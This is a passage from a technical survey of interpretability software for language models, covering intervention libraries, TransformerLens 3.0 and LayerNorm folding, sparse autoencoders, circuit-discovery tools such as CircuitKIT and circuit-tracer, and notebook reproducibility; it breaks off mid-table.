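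NDIF also runs experiments from several people on one copy of the model while keeping their interventions separate. On an ordinary computing cluster, each researcher reserves machines and loads a separate copy, which takes time and leaves expensive GPUs idle between experiments. However, NDIF users need a key, can only study models that NDIF hosts, and have to send their prompts to NDIF's computers.

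### Declared and trained interventions in pyvene

Pyvene, which Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues published in 2024, also works on existing PyTorch models. Dumas describes it as declarative, meaning that the user describes the intervention instead of writing the steps that carry it out. For example, to replace the MLP's output in layer 0 with zeros, the user specifies the layer, the component and the replacement vector, and Pyvene attaches the hooks.

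A list of interventions in pyvene is easy to save, share and repeat for every layer. NNsight is more convenient for unusual experiments, such as using a calculation on one activation to determine how to change the next. In pyvene, the user would have to fit such an experiment into the library's format or write a new type of intervention.

Pyvene can also train an intervention. This is useful because a model may store a piece of information in a direction that runs across many neurons, so that patching any one neuron misses it. Distributed alignment search, a method that pyvene supports, looks for such a direction. It takes an activation h from one sentence and an activation s from another, and replaces only the part of h that lies along the direction r, a vector of length 1:

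h′ = h + (r · s − r · h) r

For example, let h = (1, 2), s = (3, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8). Then r · h = 2.2 and r · s = 2.6, so the method moves h by 0.4 along r, which gives the new activation (1.24, 2.32). This matches s in the direction r and still matches h in the direction perpendicular to r. With several directions, the method does the same for each.

Training adjusts only r, leaving the model's weights fixed, until the swap has the effect the researcher predicted. If r represents the recipient of the drink, replacing that part of the activation with its value from a sentence about Anna should make the model answer "Anna". Success on new sentences is some evidence that the model represents the recipient this way, but it isn't proof, because training may find a direction that produces the desired answer even though the model doesn't normally use it.

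### Names and accessors in nnterp

Dumas wrote nnterp to give NNsight the uniform names that TransformerLens users were used to. It applies a list of renaming rules for each architecture and mostly follows Llama's names:

| nnterp | GPT-2 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| `layers` | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` |
| `self_attn` | `attn` | `self_attn` |
| `mlp` | `mlp` | `mlp` |
| `ln_final` | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` |
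| `lm_head` | `lm_head` | `lm_head` |

The last row is the unembedding. The original names still work, so users can mix nnterp's commands with plain NNsight. For an architecture that nnterp doesn't support by default, users supply the names in a configuration object.

Even with uniform names, `model.layers[5].output` is a tensor in some architectures and a tuple in others. Nnterp adds accessors, such as `model.layers_output[5]`, that always return the tensor. It has similar accessors for the inputs and outputs of attention blocks and MLPs, and users can assign new values to them. For example, once the code has read the output of layer 3, one line can add it to the output of layer 10. Nnterp also runs a few quick checks each time it loads a model.

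Unlike NNsight, nnterp provides some ready-made methods, including the logit lens, activation steering and Patchscope. Activation steering adds a chosen vector to the residual stream to push the model towards some behaviour. Patchscope inserts an activation from one prompt into another to see how this affects the output.

Nnterp has names for fewer parts of the model than TransformerLens does. The PyPI page for nnterp 1.3.0 lists access to queries, keys and values as a planned feature, along with helpers for gradients. Users can still patch only the queries of L9H9 with NNsight, but they have to find and split GPT-2's combined matrix output by hand. That code won't work on a model that stores its queries differently.

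### TDHook and models with several inputs

Most of these libraries are built for models that take one text and make one prediction. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) presents a library for models that don't fit this pattern, such as an image captioner or a game-playing agent made of several networks. It stores inputs, activations, gradients and scores in TensorDicts, which are collections of named tensors. An explanation method takes one TensorDict and returns another, so users can feed the result of one method into the next.

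TDHook's interventions resemble NNsight's. The user opens a run context and requests activations, and TDHook returns placeholders and attaches hooks. The model runs when the context closes, and the user can then exchange the placeholders for real values. The library needs only PyTorch and the tensordict package, and includes more than 25 ready-made methods for attribution, changing activations and analysing weights.

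These advantages may matter less for a project that only studies language models. TDHook takes PyTorch models as they are, so moving an experiment from GPT-2 to Llama still requires finding Llama's names for the same components.

### Reading the output of layer 5

The code below uses three libraries to read the output of layer 5 of GPT-2 small. All three number layers from zero, so this output is the residual stream after the sixth layer.

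```python
text = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

# TransformerLens 2
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(text)
hidden = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"]

# NNsight
model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)
with model.trace(text):
    hidden = model.transformer.h[5].output.save()

# nnterp
model = StandardizedTransformer("openai-community/gpt2")
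with model.trace(text):
    hidden = model.layers_output[5].save()
```

To do this with Llama, a TransformerLens or nnterp user only changes the model's name. An NNsight user also has to change the name of the list of layers. TransformerLens saves every activation by default, which is convenient for exploring a small model but can use up the available memory when the model is large. The user can pass a filter to save only some activations.

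The three results differ in shape. NNsight and nnterp return 14 vectors of 768 numbers, one for each token. TransformerLens returns 15 because by default it adds a beginning-of-sequence token before the text. Its developers do this even for models that weren't trained with such a token, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant.

The additional token moves "Mary" from position 1 to position 2, so code that patches position 1 would now change "When". The token can also change the activations of the other tokens, since they can attend to it. Passing `prepend_bos=False` removes it. Anyone comparing results between libraries should either do this or add the same token in the other library.

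### TransformerLens 3.0

TransformerLens 3.0 came out on 17 April 2026 with a new class, TransformerBridge, that replaces HookedTransformer. The bridge loads Hugging Face's own model and puts the uniform interface on top. An adapter for each architecture specifies where the embedding, attention blocks, MLPs and normalisation steps are. To support a new architecture, developers only have to write an adapter, which is usually much less work than converting the model.

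Larson gives this as the main reason for the change. At release, he claimed support for 48 architectures and 9,000 models. Many models share an architecture and the developers have not tested each one, so these figures indicate how many models the library should be able to load. Users can list only the verified models.

Two things change in the old example on the bridge. The loading call becomes `TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")`, and the preferred name of the activation becomes `blocks.5.hook_out`. Every component now has a `hook_in` for its input and a `hook_out` for its output. The old names still work, although Larson says version 4.0 may drop them. Short model names such as "gpt2" also still work, but produce a warning.

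HookedTransformer remains available throughout version 3, but according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables* page, the next major version will remove it. Existing projects can therefore delay migrating, but new ones should use the bridge.

Support for new architectures has since grown quickly. Larson planned a tool in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would write the first draft of an adapter. A September 2026 copy of the project's change log on GitCode includes an update that added more than two dozen adapters and names Claude Fable 5 as a co-author. The adapters cover translation, vision and audio models, as well as GPT-1.

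According to TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* page, researchers can write an adapter for their own model in a separate package and register it with one call, without waiting for the maintainers. The bridge also has experimental support for Mamba models, which have no attention heads and process text by updating a running state.

### LayerNorm folding

The bridge's biggest change in behaviour is that it leaves a model's weights as they are, whereas HookedTransformer simplified them by default when it loaded the model. The most important of these simplifications is LayerNorm folding.

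GPT-2 normalises the residual stream before each attention block and MLP, using an operation called LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a normalised vector z. It then multiplies each number by a learned scale γ (gamma) and adds a learned shift β (beta). The next matrix W, with its bias b, acts on the result:

output = W(γ ⊙ z + β) + b

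The symbol ⊙ means that each number in γ multiplies the corresponding number in z. A diagonal matrix, diag(γ), does the same thing, so the equation becomes:

output = W diag(γ) z + Wβ + b

The scale and shift can therefore move into the next matrix and its bias:

W′ = W diag(γ)

b′ = b + Wβ

The folded model computes W′z + b′, which equals the original output for every input. It no longer needs γ and β, so its normalisation step only computes z.

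For example, take one number in the vector and let γ = 2, β = 0, W = 3 and b = 0. If z is 1.5, the original model gets 2 × 1.5 = 3 after normalisation and 3 × 3 = 9 after the matrix. In the folded model, W′ is 6, the value after normalisation is 1.5, and the output is 6 × 1.5 = 9. The output is the same, but a hook placed just after normalisation reads 1.5 instead of 3.

Folding is useful for direct logit attribution, which measures how much each component adds to the logit of "Mary". Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, the unembedding weights for "Mary" were (1, 1), and the final LayerNorm had γ = (2, 0.5). One unit of the first normalised number would add 2 to the logit and one unit of the second would add 0.5, even though their unembedding weights are equal. Folding changes the weights to (2, 0.5), which match these effects. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge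 module*, the reference page for the new class, reading unembedding directions without folding gives misleading results.

HookedTransformer made three other changes by default, each of which also leaves the model's probabilities the same:

| Change | Why the probabilities stay the same | Which values change |
|---|---|---|
| Centre the weights that write to the residual stream | LayerNorm subtracts the mean anyway | The residual stream loses its mean |
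| Centre the unembedding | Softmax depends only on differences between logits | All logits at a position shift by the same amount |
| Fold the value biases into the output bias | Each head's attention weights add up to one, so the bias adds a constant | The value vectors lose their bias |

If the logits for three tokens are 5, 3 and 1, centring subtracts their mean of 3 and gives 2, 0 and −2. The difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" stays the same, but a script that records only the logit for "Mary" gets a different number.

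### Asking for the old weights

A user who moves an old script to the bridge now has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model to get these changes back. Without that call, the script may run without errors, because the functions and hook names still work, but give different results. In the example above, the hook after normalisation would return 3 instead of 1.5. Any threshold, probe or steering vector fitted to the old values would be wrong for the new ones.

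Folding does not affect every experiment. Patching an activation from one run into another gives the same output in both versions, up to rounding, as long as both runs use the same weights. Zero ablation can give different outputs, even though the two versions match on every normal input. Let β = 1 in the earlier example, with W = 3 and b = 0. Setting the value after normalisation to zero makes the original model output 3 × 0 = 0, but the folded model outputs 6 × 0 + 3 = 3, because folding moved the shift into the bias.

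Researchers should therefore report whether they used compatibility mode, especially if they ablate activations or publish activation values. The raw weights are probably the better default for comparing TransformerLens with NNsight or nnterp, because those two libraries also use Hugging Face's weights unchanged. Direct logit attribution still requires either folding or code that applies γ.

Folding doesn't work for every architecture. Nvidia's Nemotron models store γ − 1 and add the 1 back when they run. For γ = 2, the stored number is 1, and folding it directly would give W′ = 3 and an output of 4.5 instead of 9. According to the change log on GitCode, the developers turned folding off for these models. They also turned it off for EXAONE 4.0, which normalises the output of each block instead of its input, and for BitNet, which has additional normalisation steps inside its blocks. Researchers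 who want GPT-2 and EXAONE 4.0 in the same form therefore have to use the raw weights for both.

### Where the bridge still rebuilds the model

TransformerBridge wraps Hugging Face models, but to provide hooks inside attention, it often runs its own version of the attention calculation with Hugging Face's weights. This brings back some of the risk that the new design was supposed to remove.

The change log on GitCode describes an error with Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 model. Like Llama, ERNIE encodes a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers in its queries and keys. Llama pairs each number in the first half of the vector with one in the second half, while ERNIE pairs neighbouring numbers. The bridge's attention code used Llama's pairing, and the bridge's logits differed from Hugging Face's by up to 13.6. If only one of two logits is wrong by that much, the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities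 is wrong by a factor of about 800,000. The developers corrected the error in the update that added ERNIE.

Another bug affected models that the library already supported. The bridge's own components stayed in training mode, so a model with dropout in its settings could give different answers to the same prompt. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training and should be off afterwards. The developers found and fixed the bug while adding ByteDance's Seed-OSS.

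Llama 4's attention has several unusual features, so they left it entirely to Hugging Face's code. This avoids the kind of errors they found in ERNIE, but probably gives users fewer places to intervene inside attention. The old trade-off between exact computation and detailed access still applies, but to one component at a time instead of the whole model.

### Current release and missing features

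The *transformer-lens* page on depscope, an index of software packages, listed version 3.1.0 in early May 2026. Development continued through the summer, so this version number is probably out of date.

Version 3.0 couldn't split a model across several GPUs, which HookedTransformer could do. Larson hoped to add this within three months, and by June the bridge had options for it. Users can choose the number of GPUs, set a memory limit for each one, or let Hugging Face's software divide the model automatically. They can also load a quantized model, which stores weights with less precision to save memory, and pass it to the bridge. The TransformerLens migration guide lists the multi-GPU options and the context-length setting as removed, but the newer reference page includes both.

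The bridge still can't start a run partway through the model. With HookedTransformer, a user could save the residual stream before layer 10 of GPT-2 small and try many interventions from there, running only the last two of the twelve layers each time. In the bridge, Hugging Face's code controls the loop over layers. TransformerLens raises an error if the user sets `start_at_layer`, because the developers consider the possible workarounds too fragile. The bridge can stop a run early, so a user who only needs the output of layer 5 can skip the later layers.

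## Tools for learned features and circuits

The libraries in the last section give the user activations, but finding features in them takes other tools. Poché and colleagues divide this work into four steps:

1. Run the model on many texts and collect the activations at one point.
2. Learn a set of features from these activations.
3. Label each feature, usually by looking at the texts that activate it most.
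4. Score how much each feature affects the model's output.

| Step | Main tools |
|---|---|
| Collect activations | NNsight, nnterp, TransformerLens |
| Learn features | SAELens, Sparsify, Overcomplete |
| Label features | Delphi, Neuronpedia |
| Score importance | Overcomplete, Neuronpedia |
| All four | Interpreto |

SAELens, by Joseph Bloom and others, and Sparsify, from the research group EleutherAI, train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on language models. Delphi uses a language model to label learned features, and Neuronpedia is a website for browsing labelled features. Thomas Fel built Overcomplete for vision models, but Interpreto also uses it for text and takes most of its 15 learning methods from it. Interpreto collects activations with NNsight. It doesn't find circuits, and its developers don't plan to add circuit discovery.

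### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE turns an activation h into a list of feature activations z, then uses z to reconstruct h:

z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, and b and c are biases. The activation function σ keeps every number in z at zero or above. Each column of D is one feature's direction. According to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), z is often at least 32 times as long as h. For GPT-2 small, a factor of 32 would give 24,576 features for an activation of 768 numbers.

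Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise a loss, which in the basic version is:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is λ times the sum of the feature activations. Suppose h = (3, 4) and the SAE has features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct h exactly from the first two, with activations of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an activation of 5. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 with two features and 0.5 with one, so training favours the single feature.

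The penalty makes features activate slightly more weakly than they should. For example, lowering the third feature's activation from 5 to 4.95 adds only 0.0025 to the reconstruction error but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Training could also halve a feature's activation and double the length of its direction, which would halve the feature's penalty without changing the reconstruction. SAELens prevents this by multiplying each feature's penalty by the length of its direction.

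Other SAEs limit the number of active features through σ. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, and Sparsify supports only this type. JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), is a set of JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Researchers who can use such a set avoid the expense of training their own SAEs.

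### What another tool needs to load an SAE

Using an SAE in another library requires both its weights and the settings in this table. Without those settings, the library can compute the wrong features and give no error message.

| Setting | Example | If the library gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 2 2B, base version | The SAE reads activations from a model it wasn't trained on |
| Layer and hook point | Residual stream after layer 5 | The SAE reads a different activation of the same size |
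| Normalisation | Divide activations by 10 | Features switch on or off at the wrong values |
| Activation function | TopK with k = 64 | Too many or too few features are active |
| Bias convention | Subtract c from h before encoding | Every feature's value shifts |

For example, suppose an SAE takes activations divided by 10, and one of its features applies a weight of 1 and a bias of −2 to the first number in the activation. If that number is 15, the result is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the feature is off. A library that skips the division gets 15 − 2 = 13 and shows the feature as very active.

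SAELens saves the model's name, the hook point and the length of the training texts with each SAE, but each library has its own name for the same activation. The residual stream after layer 10 of Llama is `blocks.10.hook_out` in TransformerLens' new bridge and `layers.10` in Sparsify. SAELens has a separate field for the Hugging Face name, but not every SAE has it filled in.

HookedTransformer's LayerNorm folding and centring can also affect SAEs. According to SAELens' *Usage Guide*, most SAEs are trained on raw activations, and TransformerLens' default processing may break them. For example, a feature with the same weight and bias as before, but no normalisation, has a value of 3 − 2 = 1 when the activation is (3, 1). Centring subtracts the mean of 2, which leaves (1, −1), so the feature's value becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and it switches off. The developers recommend loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing`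 instead.

TransformerBridge avoids the problem by not changing the weights unless the user turns on compatibility mode. SAELens has a version for the bridge, but the guide labels it as beta and recommends HookedTransformer for models that it and the bridge both support. The guide was written while TransformerLens 3 was also in beta, and its advice will have to change when TransformerLens removes HookedTransformer.

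SAE files can also become outdated within one library. The migration guide for SAELens 6 lists more than ten training settings that the developers removed, including the one for the activation function, because each type of SAE now has its own class. The main loading function used to return three objects and now returns one. Code that expects three still works but produces a warning. The sample code on the Hugging Face page for Google's *Gemma Scope 2* still expects three.

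### Labels and importance scores

To label a feature, a tool runs the model and the SAE over many texts and saves the passages where the feature is most active. A person or a language model then reads them and writes a short description. Interpreto can also list the vocabulary tokens linked to the feature, without using a language model.

Poché and colleagues show how this works on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They took activations at layer 5 for 100 news texts, learned 20 features and had GPT-4.1-nano label the features. This took less than three minutes on a consumer graphics card. They used Semi-NMF, which splits the activations into a small number of patterns, instead of an SAE, which can take hours to train.

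Five of the first ten labels mean almost the same thing: "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators", "Entity References" and "Proper Nouns or Named Entities". Either the method learned several similar features, or the language model described different features too vaguely. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that labels depend heavily on the prompt, and that when a feature makes no sense, nobody can reliably tell whether the problem lies in the model, the features or the labelling.

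Interpreto scores importance with gradients. One of its methods multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient of the output y:

importanceᵢ = zᵢ × ∂y/∂zᵢ

This estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were zero. SAELens lets the user set the feature to zero and measure the actual change. Because the SAE's reconstruction ĥ doesn't exactly match the original activation h, the user needs to account for the error, h − ĥ, which SAELens can add back after decoding. The model then runs exactly as before until the user changes a feature. Setting feature i to zero replaces h with h − zᵢdᵢ, where zᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction, so any change in the output comes from that feature.

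Without the error term, inserting the SAE changes the output even if the user changes no features. The NNsight example in SAELens' guide sets the ten most active features at each position to zero and passes on the decoded result without the error term. Its output therefore mixes the effect of removing those features with the effect of reconstruction error. A user can separate the two by also running the SAE with no features removed.

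### Finding circuits with pairs of prompts

Circuit discovery starts from the model's own components or from learned features. Most methods for components use pairs of prompts. For the sentence about Mary and John, the corrupted version could end in "Mary gave a drink to", which changes the right answer to "John". Both versions have fourteen tokens, and they need the same length because the methods subtract activations position by position.

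Patching single activations identifies important components, but not the connections between them. To find those connections, researchers patch edges and measure the change in a metric L, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". An edge is the path from the output of one component, u, to the input of a later one, v. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if each head's query, key and value count as separate inputs, and patching each edge takes one forward pass per pair of prompts.

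Edge Attribution Patching (EAP) estimates all these effects together. Seth and colleagues give the score of an edge as:

s(u → v) = (xᵤ − xᵤ′) · ∂L/∂xᵥ

Here xᵤ is the output of u on the clean prompt, xᵤ′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and the gradient is evaluated at the clean input of v. The score estimates how much L would fall if the researcher patched the edge. EAP needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, however many edges the model has.

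The estimate assumes that L changes at a constant rate. Suppose v has only one input, from u, and L = xᵥ². If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 1, patching lowers L from 9 to 1, a drop of 8. The gradient at 3 is 6, so EAP estimates a drop of (3 − 1) × 6 = 12. EAP can also miss an edge if L is flat around the clean value, because the gradient there is zero even when patching in the corrupted value would change L.

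EAP-IG deals with this as Integrated Gradients does, by averaging the gradient over m points between the two values:

s(u → v) = (xᵤ − xᵤ′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂xᵥ, with the gradient at xᵥ′ + (k/m)(xᵥ − xᵥ′)

The sum runs from k = 1 to m. With four steps, the points in the example are 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and the gradients are 3, 4, 5 and 6. Their average is 4.5, so the score is 9, much closer to the true drop of 8. More steps would bring it even closer. EAP-IG needs m gradient computations instead of one, but still takes far less compute than patching every edge.

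### CircuitKIT

CircuitKIT contains thirteen algorithms for finding circuits, including EAP and EAP-IG. Its developers have tested six of them on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models and call this group the stable tier. They have tested the other seven only on GPT-2 with the IOI task. Ten of the thirteen belong to the EAP family, so the selection is less varied than it looks.

Seth and colleagues ran the six stable algorithms on GPT-2 small and compared each one's top 15 components with 15 attention heads, only part of the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues published. The times include two tests of each circuit.

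| Algorithm | How it works | Corrupted prompts | Heads found (of 15) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Gradient at the clean input | Needed | 9 | 66 s |
| EAP-IG | Average gradient along a straight line | Needed | 9 | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | Average gradient along a path fitted to the model | Needed | 10 | 140 s |
| ACDC | Removes edges one by one if L barely changes | Needed | 2 | 3,322 s |
| IBCircuit | Trains a mask that hides components | Not needed | 5 | 63 s |
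| CD-T | Tracks the relevant part of each activation | Not needed | 0 | 25 s |

The algorithms don't find the same circuit. CD-T chose MLPs for twelve of its fifteen components and found none of the 15 heads, yet its circuit scored 0.894 out of 1 when the researchers patched everything outside it. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor result to the test's fixed number of components, which doesn't suit a method that chooses its own number of edges. The test was also a single run with one random seed.

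The circuits in these tests are also large. At the setting Seth and colleagues used, a circuit keeps 70% of the components, or 371 of 528 in their test on Llama-3.2-1B. A circuit that large reproducing the model's behaviour is less surprising than a circuit of 15 heads doing so.

CircuitKIT can build prompt pairs from a table of examples, and can generate the corrupted prompt in each pair, such as by swapping one name for another. By default, it discards pairs whose two prompts differ in length. In a test with 334 harmful and harmless requests, this removed 69.

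**The CircuitScores record.** All thirteen algorithms save their results in the same format, called CircuitScores. A record contains:

- the task and the model
- the algorithm and its settings
- the level of detail (whole heads and MLPs, or neurons)
- a score for each component

CircuitKIT's tests and its tools for changing models all read this record. A user can therefore swap EAP-IG for IBCircuit without rewriting the rest of the experiment, and can reload a circuit without finding it again.

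Two records can still use the word "neuron" for different things. By default, CircuitKIT counts each number that an MLP block reads from or writes to the residual stream as a neuron, which gives 768 per layer in GPT-2 small. Another setting counts the MLP's 3,072 hidden units instead. Most interpretability researchers use "neuron" to mean a hidden unit, so anyone comparing two records has to check this setting first.

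CircuitKIT's source-available licence allows research, education, evaluation and auditing. It isn't an open-source licence, because it forbids commercial use and uses that weaken the safety behaviour of deployed models. Seth and colleagues chose these limits because a tool that finds the circuit behind a model's refusals could also help someone disable that circuit. Companies need a separate licence to put CircuitKIT in a product. Interpreto and SAELens use the permissive MIT licence.

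CircuitKIT runs on TransformerLens 2, with support for version 3 planned, but SAELens' support for the new bridge needs version 3. Using both probably requires separate Python environments.

### circuit-tracer

Circuit-tracer finds circuits of learned features instead of heads and MLPs. Hanna and colleagues built it with Anthropic's Fellows Program and based it on a method that Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues published in 2025. The library uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the same activation. A per-layer transcoder does this for one MLP. A cross-layer transcoder also predicts what its features add to the outputs of later MLPs. Cross-layer transcoders give simpler circuits but are harder to train.

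The library runs the model on one prompt and holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from that run. The value of each feature, before its activation function, is then a linear function of the features before it. In the simplest case, where feature i reaches feature j directly through the residual stream and normalisation changes nothing, the weight of the edge between them is:

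w(i → j) = zᵢ (dᵢ · eⱼ)

dᵢ is the direction that feature i writes and eⱼ is the direction that feature j reads. If zᵢ is 2 and the dot product is 0.5, feature i adds 1 to feature j. One backward pass from a feature gives the exact weights of all its incoming edges. EAP only estimates its edge scores, but circuit-tracer's are exact only while the attention weights stay fixed.

Circuit-tracer is a poor choice for studying the IOI circuit because its graphs treat attention weights as fixed. The S-inhibition heads supposedly work by changing where the name movers attend, and these graphs can't show why a head attends to one name rather than another. The graphs also contain error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reconstruct, so a graph explains little if much of the answer comes from these nodes.

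Hanna and colleagues tried the library on Gemma 2 2B with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained features for Texas between Dallas and the answer, Austin. To test these features, the researchers multiplied them by −4 and raised features for California, found with a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303.

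This is good evidence that the features can control which state the model uses. It is weaker evidence about what they do at normal strength, because the model would rarely produce such extreme values on its own.

As of November 2025, circuit-tracer worked on models of up to 14 billion parameters. For Gemma 2 2B, it needed a single GPU with at least 15 GB of memory. Its default backend is TransformerLens. An experimental NNsight backend supports more models but is slower.

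### From an SAE to a circuit

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE with Sparsify on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. She finds a feature that seems to represent Texas and wants to know whether it leads to the answer "Austin". To find out, she has to pass her files through several tools.

1. **Sparsify to SAELens.** SAELens needs a custom loader for SAEs from other libraries, which translates the weights and settings. She can skip this if she trains with SAELens or uses Gemma Scope, which SAELens can already load.
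2. **SAELens to NNsight.** The SAE is an ordinary PyTorch module, so the weights need no conversion. She has to translate the hook name and check the output format. The guide's NNsight example reads `output[0]`, which is right if the layer returns a tuple. If it returns a bare tensor, this takes the first text in the batch instead.
3. **Features to labels.** She runs the SAE over many texts, saves the passages that activate the Texas feature most, and passes them to a labelling tool. Neuronpedia has a public file format for these passages. The label applies only to that feature number in that SAE, since another SAE may have different features in a different order.
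4. **Labelled SAE to circuit-tracer.** No file conversion can do this, because an SAE for the residual stream is not a transcoder. She needs transcoders for all 26 MLPs in the model, and has to find and label the Texas features again. A library by Samuel Marks and colleagues, feature-circuits, does find circuits of SAE features, but has no interactive tool for labelling them.
5. **Circuit to intervention.** Circuit-tracer stores the labelled circuit in a web address. She can extract the features from it and give circuit-tracer each one's layer, token position, number and new value.

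Ready-made transcoders make the fourth step much easier. Hanna and colleagues list sets for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers who train their own must upload the weights, a configuration file specifying where each transcoder reads and writes, and the texts that most activate each feature, in Neuronpedia's format. They may also have to write a loading function. As of November 2025, the code for producing those texts had not been released.

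More ready-made files have become available since then. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the new set includes SAEs for every layer of Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, as well as cross-layer transcoders. However, the same team has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, so similar sets for future models aren't guaranteed.

There is still no documented way to convert a circuit-tracer graph into a CircuitScores record. The record holds scores for heads, MLPs and neurons, but not for learned features. Seth and colleagues call SAE features a natural next addition. For now, a researcher comparing the Texas circuit with one from EAP-IG has to decide which features correspond to which components, then write her own conversion.

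## Notebook, browser and command line

Most of the libraries described so far are Python packages, and researchers often run them in notebooks. Some also have a web page or terminal commands, so people can get explanations without writing Python. The interface affects what users can change, how many examples they can process, and whether anyone can repeat the result later. The interfaces can be compared on a single task, that of finding which words in the sentence about Mary and John led GPT-2 small to answer "Mary".

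### Notebooks

A notebook is a document that combines text, code and results. The user writes code in boxes called cells and runs them one at a time, and each result appears below its cell. Jupyter is the most widely used notebook program. With Inseq, the task fits in one cell:

```python
import inseq

text = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
model = inseq.load_model("gpt2", "integrated_gradients")
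out = model.attribute(text, text + " Mary")
out.show()
```

The second argument of `attribute` fixes the answer, so Inseq scores each input word's contribution to "Mary" rather than to a longer continuation. The last line displays the scores as a coloured table.

Sarti and colleagues advertise analyses in three lines of code and list "beginner-friendly" among their design principles. Beginner-friendliness is their goal, not the result of a test with beginners. The user still has to install compatible versions of several packages and know what Integrated Gradients measures.

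In return, the user can change any part of the analysis. They can run a second attribution method on the same sentence by changing the method's name, then use another library in the next cell to patch one of the model's attention heads. For a dataset, Inseq accepts a list of sentences and processes them in batches.

A saved notebook contains the code, the results and numbers showing the order in which the user ran the cells. It doesn't contain the variables in memory or the versions of the installed packages, so someone else may be unable to repeat the analysis.

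### Hidden state

Users can run notebook cells in any order, and Jupyter keeps every variable in memory until they restart the kernel. Suppose a researcher loads GPT-2 with Integrated Gradients in one cell and computes the scores in the next. She then changes the method in the first cell to plain gradients but forgets to rerun both cells. The notebook now shows plain gradients in the code and Integrated Gradients scores below it, and a reader can't see the mismatch.

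Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, in *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, call this a hidden state. It can arise in three ways:

- **Editing a cell after running it**, as in the example above.
- **Running a cell twice.** If the cell adds a sentence's scores to a list, that sentence counts double in the average.
- **Deleting a cell after running it.** If the cell defined `text`, the rest of the notebook works until someone restarts Jupyter.

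One study collected 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub projects created between 2013 and April 2018. Of those with a clear execution order, 36.36% had cells out of order and 76.90% had gaps in the cell numbers. A gap means the author ran a cell more than once or deleted one. The researchers point out that this only makes hidden state possible, because the missing run may not have changed any variables.

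### Rerunning published notebooks

Pimentel and colleagues also tried to rerun 863,878 of the notebooks, and two later studies did the same with other collections. In *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, Samuel and Mietchen (2023) used notebooks that accompany scientific papers. In *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (2025) used notebooks from GitHub projects with at least four stars, to exclude abandoned experiments.

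| Study | Notebooks | Ran without errors | Gave the same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 | 24.11% | 4.03% |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 10,388 | 11.6% | 8.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 42,546 | 18.5% | Not tested |

The percentages aren't directly comparable because Samuel and Mietchen counted only notebooks whose listed packages they could install, while Pimentel and colleagues also counted those whose packages failed to install.

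The 4.03% figure is probably too low. Pimentel and colleagues ran the cells in numbered order rather than from top to bottom, and acknowledge that this may have lowered the result. On the Jupyter forum, one commenter called the choice peculiar and noted that the study defined "same" results very strictly. According to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), the team later tried different cell orders, which raised the share of reproducible notebooks from 4.90% to 15.04%.

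Missing packages cause more notebook failures than hidden states do. In Nguyen and colleagues' sample, 55.2% of all notebooks stopped because Python couldn't find a package, and about a quarter listed the packages they needed. Only 0.9% stopped because a variable or function was undefined. Just five notebooks had the definition later in the document, as happens when an author runs cells out of order.

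However, these figures don't rule out hidden state. The researchers recorded only the first error in each notebook, so a missing package could have concealed a missing variable further down. Hidden state also doesn't always cause an error. The notebook with the wrong method in its code would run without an error and give different scores.

None of these studies covered interpretability notebooks specifically. Such notebooks are probably at least as fragile, because updates to Transformers and TransformerLens have changed the format or values of activations without causing an error.

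Pimentel and colleagues recommend listing the exact version of every package, then restarting Jupyter and running the whole notebook from top to bottom before sharing it. A stronger measure is to share a container, which bundles the notebook with all the software it needs. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) presents software that builds containers automatically, and reports that notebooks ran more reliably with it in a test of 443 notebooks.

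### Browser tools

In a browser tool, the user can type the sentence about Mary and John and click on the result. Four tools show how much these interfaces differ:

| Tool | Models | Can users enter their own text? |
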